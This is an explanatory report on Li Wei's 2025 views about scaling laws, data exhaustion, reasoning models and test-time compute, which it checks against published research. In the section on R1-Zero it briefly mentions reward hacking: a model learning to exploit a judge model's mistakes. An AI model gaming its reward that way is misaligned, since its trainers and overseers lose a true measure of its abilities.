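# Li Wei (立委) on scaling laws, AGI and the pace of AI progress

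## Who is Li Wei, and what are scaling laws?

Li Wei, who publishes under the pen name 立委 (Liwei), is a Chinese specialist in language processing and a former vice president of engineering on the large-model team at Mobvoi, a Beijing AI company. In early 2025 he wrote and spoke about whether large language models will keep improving as companies give them more data and computing power. Such a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. A scaling law is a measured relationship between the model's performance and its size, its training data or the computing power used. Li accepts that these laws held for years, but he questions how much further each can go and whether they are enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines by the share of human work that AI can replace.

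His former title at Mobvoi comes from a single source, *True Story Behind DeepSeek* (立委, 2025), which introduces him as Dr. Wei Li. It is a transcript he posted of a livestream interview with InfoQ, a technology publisher, about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Mobvoi was one of many Chinese start-ups that turned to language models after ChatGPT. Qu's *How a former Google scientist is trying to ride the wave* reported the launch of its model, Xuliehouzi, or "Sequencing Monkey". Mobvoi's founder, Li Zhifei, is a different person from Li Wei.

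Li Wei is very probably the Dr. Wei Li profiled in Simon Fraser University's *Leveraging Linguistics* (2015). That Wei Li completed a doctorate in linguistics at the Canadian university in 2001 and later became chief scientist at NetBase, where he designed software that mined social media for opinions about products, for clients such as Coca-Cola and Pizza Hut. The name, doctorate and field all match, but neither NetBase nor Simon Fraser comes up in the InfoQ interview, so this is an inference.

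The bibliography site csauthors.net lists, under *Wei Li*, twelve papers published between 1999 and 2008 by a NetBase researcher. If these papers are Li Wei's, he was working with machine learning two decades before he commented on DeepSeek, and his career was not confined to rule-based language processing, in which linguists write grammars and dictionaries by hand and a program applies them to text. One paper, on an "expert lexicon" for English phrasal verbs, sounds like rule-based work. Others concern bootstrapping, clustering and weakly supervised learning, all methods by which a program learns patterns from examples.

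Li Wei is easy to confuse with other researchers of the same name. The computer science bibliography dblp numbers its Wei Lis, and the list in dblp's *Wei Li 0101* runs past 230. The NetBase researcher is number 0003. Number 0101, at Peking University's computational linguistics laboratory, and number 0176, in Baidu's language processing department, work in fields close enough to his to cause confusion. Even the record for 0003 seems to include someone else's work, since dblp's *BibTeX records* list a 2024 paper on flying microrobots alongside his 2008 paper on information extraction.

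### The texts and their value as evidence

Li's statements on scaling come from his column on Tencent Cloud's developer community, a Chinese site for programmers. He reportedly also has a personal blog and another on ScienceNet, a blogging site for Chinese researchers, but searches of both found no dated posts on scaling.

Li's fullest statement of his views is an essay of 14 February 2025, *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?* It is also the best evidence of what he thinks, because he argues in his own name. But the essay grew out of a discussion among friends, and some of its best-known lines are theirs. A "Professor Bai" supplied the opening summary, and a "Dr. Lu" contributed the remarks on S-curves. The division into stages comes from Zhang Junlin, whose article on DeepSeek prompted the discussion.

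Li also wrote a shorter post, *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models*, dated 3 March. It links to a Chinese post with a matching title, so the English may be a translation, and an argument should not depend on a single word of it. The InfoQ interview, which he posted on 16 February, is an edited transcript. It is good evidence for positions he states outright, including his test for AGI, but weaker evidence for his exact wording. Its closing paragraph, a tidy tribute to DeepSeek's importance, reads more like an editor's summary than an interview answer.

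A fourth text in the column, *03 deep research* (2025), should not count as Li's opinion. He posted it on 20 March, and it begins with a chatbot's reply to an assignment to investigate the prospects of reasoning models, with a list of topics and a promise of a detailed report. "Deep research" is a chatbot feature that searches the web and writes up the results, and "03" is presumably OpenAI's model o3. An appendix is headed "Gemini Deep Research", after Google's version of the feature.

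That appendix contains tags such as "[User Query]" and "[User Input 1]", which mark material that the user supplied. According to one passage, models later correct about 68% of their logical errors themselves on standard mathematical reasoning tasks. This looks like an experimental finding, but its only source is the tag "[User Input 1]", meaning the number came from the prompt. The tags give some idea of what Li was asking about, such as the complaint that reasoning models make up in length what they lack in depth. They do not show that he agrees with the answers or wrote all of the input. Tencent's label for original work appears on both this report and his essays, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

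### Three places to spend computing power

Li's argument depends on how developers use computing power. The first use is pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. It is usually the largest single use, and the developer does it once per model.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the pre-trained model behaves. In the interview, Li says early post-training was mostly fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, with some reinforcement learning to match human preferences. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. Post-training plays a much larger role in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Their developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers.

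The third place is the answer itself. Every token a model writes takes computation, so a reply with ten thousand tokens of working takes roughly ten times as much as a reply of one thousand. Engineers call this test-time compute, and unlike the computation used in training, it recurs with every question. Li's English texts use "reasoning" and "inference" (running a finished model) inconsistently, probably because Chinese has one word, 推理, for both. The interview calls this stage "the reasoning phase", while the March post calls o1 and R1 "inference models".

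People outside Li's circle also use the three-stage scheme. Briski's post on NVIDIA's blog, *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, presents pre-training, post-training and test-time scaling as three distinct laws. NVIDIA sells the chips used for all three, so it has an obvious commercial interest in this view. Li's March post starts from a picture of three S-curves behind a "Mr. Huang", very likely NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Of the three, pre-training has the best-known published formula.

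### The Chinchilla formula

The formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and takes its nickname from Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text. Lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
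- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of training removes that.
- A and α (alpha) set how large the error from limited model size is, and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and β (beta) do the same for the error from limited data as D grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, recorded each model's final loss, and fitted the formula's five constants to the results. They measured the error of the fit with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outlying runs. They published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

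Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. With N = 70 billion, the model-size term A/N^α comes to 0.083. With D = 1.4 trillion, the data term B/D^β comes to 0.163. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.937. Now keep the model the same and give it ten times the data, then a hundred times:

| Training tokens | Data term | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
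|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.937 | |
| 14 trillion | 0.086 | 1.859 | 0.078 |
| 140 trillion | 0.045 | 1.818 | 0.041 |

Each tenfold increase multiplies the data term by 10^−0.28, or about 0.52, so the second increase lowers the loss by roughly half as much as the first. It also requires ten times as many new tokens (126 trillion, against 12.6 trillion), so the reduction in loss per new token is about nineteen times smaller. The loss can be pictured as the number of equally likely next tokens the model is in effect choosing between, which goes from 6.9 to 6.4 to 6.2.

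More data alone could never bring this model's loss below 1.773, because the model-size term would not change, so developers enlarge both the model and the data. Pre-training takes roughly C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with fixed computing power, a bigger model means less data. At the best split, a slightly larger model would lower the loss exactly as much as the resulting cut in data would raise it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows by calculus that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). With the published constants, those exponents are about 0.45 and 0.55. Since they are nearly equal, model and data should grow almost in step, and Chinchilla's own ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb.

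*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier models such as GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, far below the ratio of 20. It stresses that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects to answer many questions may prefer a smaller model trained on far more data, since it is cheaper to run.

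Returns diminish even with the ideal split. With the best N and D, both shrinking terms in the formula fall as C^−0.15, so ten times the computing power still leaves about 70% of the removable error.

The formula's general shape is more reliable than its exact numbers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants after finding that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding in the printed values biased the predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller runs and found that its errors in predicting larger ones grew as the gap in computing power widened. The 140-trillion-token row illustrates how the law behaves and should not be read as a forecast.

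### Power laws and S-curves

The two shrinking terms in the formula are power laws, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the data term by 0.52. The absolute gains are largest at the start and then shrink, without any point at which progress suddenly speeds up or stops.

An S-curve rises slowly at first, then speeds up, and then levels off near a ceiling. Test scores often follow this shape when plotted against computing power on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, partly because no score can exceed 100%.

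A steady fall in a model's error rate can produce an uneven rise in its test scores. Suppose that a test question takes ten steps, that the model must get every step right, and that its chance of error at each step halves with every tenfold increase in computing power, which is a power law. If the error rate starts at 40% per step and mistakes are independent, the share of questions answered correctly goes from 0.6% to 11%, 35%, 60%, 78% and 88%. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though the error rate halves each time. Someone who saw only the scores might mistake the rapid rise for a breakthrough and the later slowdown for a limit on progress.

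Li and his colleagues move between the two ideas without saying so. In the February essay, Bai says in summary that piling up resources cannot bring infinite growth, that only S-shaped growth is possible, and that returns must diminish. But returns also diminish under a power law, starting from the first token, so diminishing returns are not evidence for an S-curve. In the same essay, Lu objects that the term "scaling law" is becoming overloaded. Lu's own S-curves describe how one technology reaches its ceiling and another takes over, not how prediction error changes.

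The colleagues also count different curves. Bai's three track the kind of knowledge being learned, which is first language, then common sense, then logical reasoning. Common sense is sparser than language in ordinary text, so it takes more computing power to extract. Logical reasoning is so sparse there that reinforcement learning with synthetic data becomes the more sensible route. Zhang's three track stages of spending, and the first would include both of Bai's first two. Li uses Zhang's version and treats an S-curve as a relation between resources invested and performance gained, but doesn't specify a unit for performance.

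The missing unit matters when Li writes in the March post that the scaling laws for pre-training "appear to have plateaued". He could mean that measured loss has stopped following the formula, in which case the law has broken down, or that another tenfold increase now brings too little improvement to justify its price, in which case the law still holds as Hoffmann and colleagues published it. He gives no loss figures to show which he means.

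## Does he think pre-training is running out of data?

In the InfoQ interview, Li says that pre-training has used up nearly all the good text available and may have "hit a wall". In the essay he posted two days earlier, he explains why models keep learning from more text long after one might expect the gains to stop. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because a model may still be able to learn from more text when little good text is left to train it on.

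### Why more text keeps helping

In his February essay, Li asks why the scaling law continued to hold as training sets grew from hundreds of billions of tokens to trillions. He starts from the common intuition that each new batch of text should teach the model less, because more of it repeats what the developer has already collected, even after filtering and deduplication.

Li begins by arguing that training a language model compresses a mass of text into the regularities behind it, including common sense and encyclopedic knowledge. The model is not a database, he says, and its training does not aim to store the details of rare documents.

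Those regularities have many dimensions, whereas text has only one, since words come one after another. Li's example is "cat chases mouse", which draws on knowledge of species, predators and prey, movement through space, and who acts on whom. Each of these can vary separately, so ten predators, ten kinds of prey and ten settings allow a thousand combinations. Li concludes that varied new text helps a model abstract the patterns more precisely, as long as the text is not completely redundant.

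This explains why the gain from more text might stay above zero, but not how large it would be. The two halves of the argument are also in tension. If ten predators, ten prey and ten settings combined freely, a model could learn the thirty items and one rule for combining them, and most of the thousand sentences would teach it nothing. A good compressor should therefore need far less text than the number of combinations suggests. Something else must explain why more text would keep helping, most likely everything in language that is rare or irregular.

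Zou (2025) explains scaling laws in terms of rare patterns in *Can We Derive Scaling Law From First Principles?*, a manuscript on a personal website. Zou ranks the patterns in language from most to least common and assumes that the frequency of the k-th pattern is proportional to k^−α, with α above 1. A model learns the common patterns first, because they cause the most error. In a simple version of the derivation, a model trained on D tokens has seen every pattern that appears at least once in them, which is roughly the first D^(1/α) patterns. The remaining error is the combined frequency of all the rarer patterns, and it shrinks as D^(−(α−1)/α).

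That is a power law, and it matches the data exponent of 0.28 in the Chinchilla formula if α is about 1.39. In this account, there is always another pattern to learn, but each is rarer than the last and so takes more text to find.

Professor Bai's three S-curves, which Li summarises at the start of the essay, also depend on how thinly knowledge is spread through text. But Zou's patterns become rarer gradually, which produces one smooth curve. The smooth fall in loss that Hoffmann and colleagues measured looks more like Zou's curve, although Bai may have meant visible abilities, which can appear in steps while the loss falls steadily.

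### What redundant text costs

Li's proviso rules out only complete redundancy, but data can also be partly redundant. In *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of redundancy using more than 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the study in July 2025 as *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*.

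The researchers grouped similar texts into clusters and defined a cluster's density as the number of texts in it divided by the volume they occupy. Their measure for a whole dataset also includes the distance between clusters. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection from 22 domains, had a density of 0.64. Removing duplicates lowered it to 0.56, and selecting texts for low density lowered it to 0.47. Models with 100 million and 800 million parameters improved more slowly on dense data than on sparse data.

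Chen and colleagues also found that losses late in training tended to be higher than a curve fitted to the early part would predict. They therefore multiplied each of the two shrinking terms in the Chinchilla formula by a factor that grows as training goes on, and compared the average prediction errors:

| Training tokens | Error of the ordinary law | Error of the modified law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.76% | 0.89% |
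| 30 billion | 1.15% | 0.25% |
| 500 billion | 2.45% | 0.16% |

The ordinary law did slightly better on the shortest runs and much worse on the longest. This is evidence that gains can diminish even faster than the published power law implies.

The researchers identified two causes, redundancy and training a small model on too much text. As the number of tokens per parameter rose to about 50, extra computing power reduced the loss at a slower and slower rate. Between 50 and 1,700 tokens per parameter, the rate stayed roughly constant. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. If such a model's progress slows, its developer may need a larger model, and more text would not help much.

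The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. For varied data, Chen and colleagues write the information gained from n samples as I₀ × n, a total that grows with n. For redundant data they write I₀ × n^−α, which shrinks as n grows, and they put both into the same equation for performance. Taken literally, the second version means that a model gets worse with every sample added. They probably meant the gain from each additional sample, not the total.

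The low-density results support Li's claim that varied text helps, and the other results don't refute it. But the experiments also support the intuition he set out to answer, since redundancy reduced the gains well before the text was completely redundant. It is uncertain how far this carries over to leading models, because the largest model in the study was a tenth of Chinchilla's size. The researchers want to repeat the work with larger models and more tokens.

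### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of the supply. It puts the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can usefully repeat it. It projects that, if trends continue, language models will use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text.

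By that estimate, Li spoke too soon when he said in February 2025 that pre-training had nearly exhausted the good data. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock. Li was referring to "high-quality natural data", and a strict enough standard of quality would make the supply much smaller, but he gives no standard or source.

In the Chinchilla formula, going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would cut the data term from 0.084 to 0.036, which gives a rough idea of how much the remaining text would help. A model trained on all 300 trillion at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would have 15 trillion parameters and need about 46,000 times as much computing power to train as Chinchilla did. For a developer who follows that ratio, the cost of computing could become a limit before the supply of text does.

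AI companies cannot always get the text that exists. Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells* cites a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, which found that between 2023 and 2024 website owners blocked AI companies from a quarter of high-quality data sources. Marginal Revolution's *Are LLMs running out of data?* (2024) argues that supply is elastic, and that at some price companies could perhaps obtain data that nobody has yet offered them.

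Training on the same text again helps only up to a point. ArXivIQ (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, summarises experiments by Konwoo Kim and colleagues on a future with plenty of computing power and little good data. With the standard recipes, both enlarging the model and repeating the data eventually led to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training text at the expense of general patterns. Li's argument would also lead us to expect trouble from repetition, since a repeated sentence contains no new combination.

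Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers might get round the limit with synthetic data (text that models write), with learning carried over from fields where data is plentiful, or with methods that learn more from each token. But anonymous notes on a Korean blog, life-explorer, describe an experiment in which synthetic text began to repeat itself in meaning at about a tenth of the size at which web text did. The notes also describe duplicates that ordinary filters miss, such as an English article and its Korean translation, which a capable model treats as the same information. The blog is a weak source, but if the finding is right, redundancy grows as models improve, because better models recognise more texts as repeating the same information.

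### Are his two statements compatible?

A scaling law can still hold when there is no more text to train on. The formula itself predicts a wall of sorts if the data stops growing, because the data term then stays constant and the loss approaches a floor as developers use more computing power to train larger models.

So Li's claims that varied text always helps and that little of it remains are consistent. His remarks about the future of pre-training are harder to reconcile. In the essay, he writes that its scaling laws "can remain stable long-term" and have shown "considerable sustainability", and his doubts are about reasoning models instead. In the interview, he says that pre-training is in decline and that reasoning models are the way forward.

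His reasoning in the essay reduces the conflict with the interview. He argues that pre-training can continue for months because it does not make the finished model slower to answer. This argument concerns how long users will wait and does not address the supply of text. The essay and the interview therefore deal with different limits, though a reader who saw only one of them would misjudge which kind of scaling worried him. The posting dates do not prove that he changed his mind in two days, because he posted an edited transcript of an earlier livestream.

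In his post of 3 March, Li described the end of the pre-training era as a "community consensus". His known dated statements on the subject all fall within the same eighteen days, too short a period to show a trend.

### What Sutskever said, and when

Li credits that consensus to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and former chief scientist, who had left to start Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever made the claim at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in Vancouver. The talk was on 13 December 2024, going by Benzinga, which places it on a Friday, and Best of AI's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about* (2024), which dates The Verge's report to 14 December.

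Ilya Sutskever told his audience that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He said that computing power keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the world had reached "peak data".

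In the February interview, Li puts the declaration "about six months ago", or around August 2024, but the talk was only two months old. Sutskever had also told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued, a remark discussed in *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, but that was in November 2024, which is also too late to match Li's date.

The mistake affects Li's account of cause and effect. He says that Sutskever and others declared the era over, that the industry then looked for new ways to grow, and that this search led to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. But OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, before either of Sutskever's statements, so his public warning cannot have prompted the work on o1. Researchers may well have worried about data in private long before then.

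Li also made a stronger claim than Sutskever did. Sutskever said that pre-training would end, and Li wrote in March that the community agreed it had ended. Low (2024), reposting a news report of the talk, notes that Sutskever thought existing data could still take AI further. The reply on Marginal Revolution also shows that not everyone agreed.

### GPT-5 and the pace of progress since

Li also pointed to the delay of GPT-5, which had reportedly brought limited returns on a huge investment in computing power. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* relays such accounts from OpenAI insiders, who said that GPT-4's intended successor, code-named Orion, was not reliably better than GPT-4. Employees at Google and Anthropic described similar disappointments, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*.

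OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in late February 2025, and GPT-5 followed in August. In the Chinese commentary *算力是伪命题,数据才是真瓶颈?*, datayuan (2026) calls data the real bottleneck and finds the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less exciting than the one before it. But a delay alone is poor evidence about training, because it can have other causes. In the Taiwanese newsletter *當 Fable 一夜被關掉*, for example, iamhlb (2026) reports that OpenAI later postponed the public release of its GPT-5.6 models because the US government asked it to.

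In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) saw no sign that progress in AI as a whole was slowing that year, whatever happened to pre-training. He does recall that at the start of the year, scaling still worked but did not much change how models felt to use.

A year of progress does not show whether Li was right about pre-training. Even Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, measures finished models, so it cannot show how much of a gain came from pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought or better data. Models would probably have kept improving whether reasoning models had taken over from a stalled pre-training stage, as Li suggested, or pre-training had never stalled.

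## Does he think reasoning models can keep progress going?

On 14 February 2025, Li doubted whether letting a reasoning model work for longer would keep improving its results. On 3 March he was hopeful. In between, he had tried a product that spent several minutes on a single request, and decided that the extra time improved the results. Throughout, he admired the way DeepSeek had trained its reasoning model.

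### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. R1 is the finished product, and R1-Zero is the experiment behind it. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program scores them by fixed rules. In mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a box so the program can compare it with the known result. For programming problems, the program runs the code on test cases. A second rule rewards the model for keeping its chain of thought between a pair of tags. Neither rule checks whether the chain of thought makes sense. The researchers decided against using another neural network as a judge because a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes (reward hacking).

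Training then compares the answers within each group. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes sixteen answers, of which four are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in small steps. If all sixteen are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that is already right some of the time.

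V3-Base was. It solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students. After thousands of training steps, R1-Zero solved 71.0%, close to the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1:

| Test | R1-Zero | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 71.0% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 86.7% | 83.3% |
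| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 63.4% |

In the InfoQ interview, Li calls the Zero research the most brilliant part of the paper. R1-Zero needed only questions with known answers to learn to reason. Many developers had believed this required "process data", meaning solutions in which someone has written out or checked every step. Such data is hard to get, and Li thought that doing without it would let specialists in other fields train their own reasoning models. He says even the best models are right only 60–70% of the time in specific applications, but a useful product needs at least 80–85%. Programmers he knew had found that reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on examples, though it took far more computing power.

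Li compares R1-Zero to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered board games without studying human play. The comparison goes too far, since R1-Zero started from V3, a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Li himself relies on that training when the interviewer asks what keeps such a model from going off track. He answers that V3 had already learned to write coherently, and he puts the risk at close to zero.

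R1-Zero did go off track in a milder way. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of long chains of thought, some of them R1-Zero outputs that people had tidied up. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. So final answers were enough to teach reasoning, as Li says, but DeepSeek still used some process data to make R1.

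### Two curves or three?

In his February essay, Li merges the last two of Zhang Junlin's three curves, reinforcement learning and test-time compute. He writes that a user can switch on R1's chain of thought with a "deepthink" button but cannot get a better answer by making the model work longer. R1 may need several times as much computation as V3 for the same problem, but only because its training led it to write at length.

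He contrasts this with AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which explored possible continuations during the game. R1 writes one token after another like any other language model, so Li calls its slow thinking an illusion. He argues that if nobody can adjust the amount of test-time compute, there is no separate scaling law for it.

Li also worried about delay, because longer chains of thought, unlike longer pre-training, slow down every answer. Users have limited patience, so he expected reasoning models to run into practical limits quickly.

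*Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the same month as Li's essay, also says that the approach of o1 and R1 "lacks controllability". R1-Zero's training run also fits Li's single curve. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands while its scores rose, so the run alone cannot show how much of the gain came from reasoning better and how much from reasoning for longer.

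But Li's phrase "fixed during training" is too strong. R1-Zero learned to go back over its steps and try other approaches, so some of the exploration that Li found missing can happen within the chain of thought, one attempt after another. And establishing a scaling law only requires someone to vary the computing power and measure the result, even if ordinary users can't adjust it themselves.

OpenAI had done that five months earlier. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on the AIME against reinforcement learning compute in one chart and test-time compute in another. Accuracy rises steadily in both. The second chart is direct evidence for Zhang's third curve.

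Anyone can also spend more on an answer by asking the same question many times. In the paper Li praised, taking the most common of 64 answers raised R1-Zero's score from 71.0% to 86.7%. For o1, OpenAI reports 74% with one answer, 83% with the most common of 64, and 93% when a trained scorer picked the best of 1,000. The attempts can run at the same time, so the user need not wait much longer, but 64 answers cost 64 times as much as one.

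### Setting the length of the chain of thought

Two weeks before Li's essay, OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a small reasoning model with low, medium and high effort settings. Developers could choose among all three, and paying ChatGPT users between medium and high. On the AIME, o3-mini roughly matched the older o1-mini at low effort and o1 at medium effort. At high effort it scored 83.6%, beating both. At medium effort, it responded in 7.7 seconds on average, against 10.2 for o1-mini, so a newer model could be both better and faster. Li's description of R1 was accurate, but he was wrong to generalize it to all reasoning models.

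In *s1*, also published in January, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that outside researchers could control the length of a chain of thought. They fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the marker that ends the chain of thought and added the word "Wait". The model then continued, and sometimes corrected a mistake. In one example, it first counted two r's in "raspberry", then changed its answer to three.

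This raised the model's AIME score from 50% to 57%, which is only two more correct answers on a 30-problem test. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", when the model tended to fall into repetitive loops. The model's context window, which limits how much text it can handle at once, was another limit. Li was wrong that nobody could adjust test-time compute, but the early plateau is the kind of limit he expected.

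Length alone did not make answers better either. When Muennighoff and colleagues had the model regenerate each answer until it fitted a length limit, accuracy was higher with stricter limits. They suspect that the short answers were often on the right track from the start, while in the long ones the model had made mistakes and was backtracking. They also found that the model from before their fine-tuning did not match the fine-tuned version, even when it voted over as many as 64 answers. Training affects how much a model gains from extra test-time compute, so Li had reason to link the two, even though researchers can measure them separately.

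User control over reasoning became more common during 2025. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert lists models from that year whose chain of thought users can switch on and off, and one with three levels of reasoning effort.

### The March revision

In the March post, Li recalls telling Zhang that he had seen no real test-time scaling, because the model alone determines how long it works. Zhang agreed, for the time being. Li then used OpenAI's deep research feature for a few days. He writes that o3-mini normally took a minute or two, and that pressing the deep research button could extend this to ten minutes. He concluded that "even with the same model, different inference times produce different results", and called this a precursor of test-time scaling.

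OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) states that the feature ran on a version of the then-unreleased o3, not on the smaller o3-mini. Deep research is an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as web search. OpenAI had also trained it with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, so Li was mistaken in thinking that this kind of agent left the model unchanged. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, deep research scored 26.6% and o3-mini at high effort scored 13.0%. Deep research had a different model, extra training, web access and more time, so the comparison can't show how much the time contributed.

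Li's conclusion holds despite the mistake. In the same announcement, OpenAI plotted deep research's success rate against the maximum number of times it could use its tools, and reported that it did better the more it browsed and reasoned. The effort setting in o3-mini would have been an even simpler test for Li, since it changes only how long the same model works.

The revision also weakens his argument about delay. OpenAI tells users of deep research to do something else until they get a notification. People who won't watch a screen for ten minutes may happily wait that long for a report. Li now imagined models working for hours or days on projects that would take human researchers months or years. He hoped both the reinforcement learning curve and the test-time curve would keep rising "for some time", so he had accepted Zhang's three. This is his latest known dated statement on reasoning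 models and agents.

### What longer reasoning costs

The philosopher Toby Ord examined how much computing power these gains require. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that in both of OpenAI's o1 charts, each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computing power. A straight line on such a chart means that equal gains in accuracy require more and more computing power.

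By Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore take a 10,000-fold increase. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

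At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to the total computing power used in training, because they were doing so little of it. If it uses 1% as much computing power as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in October 2025 that leading companies were approaching this point. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* similarly expects the growth of reasoning training to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training as a whole. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take between six and seven years.

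This supports Li's February doubts about whether reasoning models can keep improving, but for a different reason. Li worried mainly about how long users would wait. In Ord's analysis, extra spending yields more when it goes to test-time compute than to reinforcement learning, which becomes unaffordable first. However, the cost of longer answers recurs with every question.

Ord's figures are rough because they come from a few charts, mostly for one mathematics contest, and OpenAI left the amounts of computing power off the o1 charts. Better training methods could also get more out of the same computing power, and a curve for one generation of models cannot show that.

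### A week on the Riemann hypothesis

In the February essay, Li anticipates a reply to his argument about delay. He writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic "might argue" that a week of computing is well worth it for an extremely hard problem that would take human teams decades, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or designing the next generation of aerospace vehicles. He doesn't quote either of them.

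He objected that nobody had come close to showing that language models could solve such problems. He also argued that extreme cases are not typical, so they cannot serve as data points for a lasting scaling law.

A result in mathematics has since answered the first objection. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

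On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted every step. The proof would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out as text, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026).

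MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the model was not left alone for a week. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is closer to what Li described. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic had a group of Claude agents translate the theorem's proof into Lean. The agents finished after eleven days, during which people occasionally commented on priorities but contributed no mathematics. They had known results to build on, though, because mathematicians had proved the theorem decades earlier.

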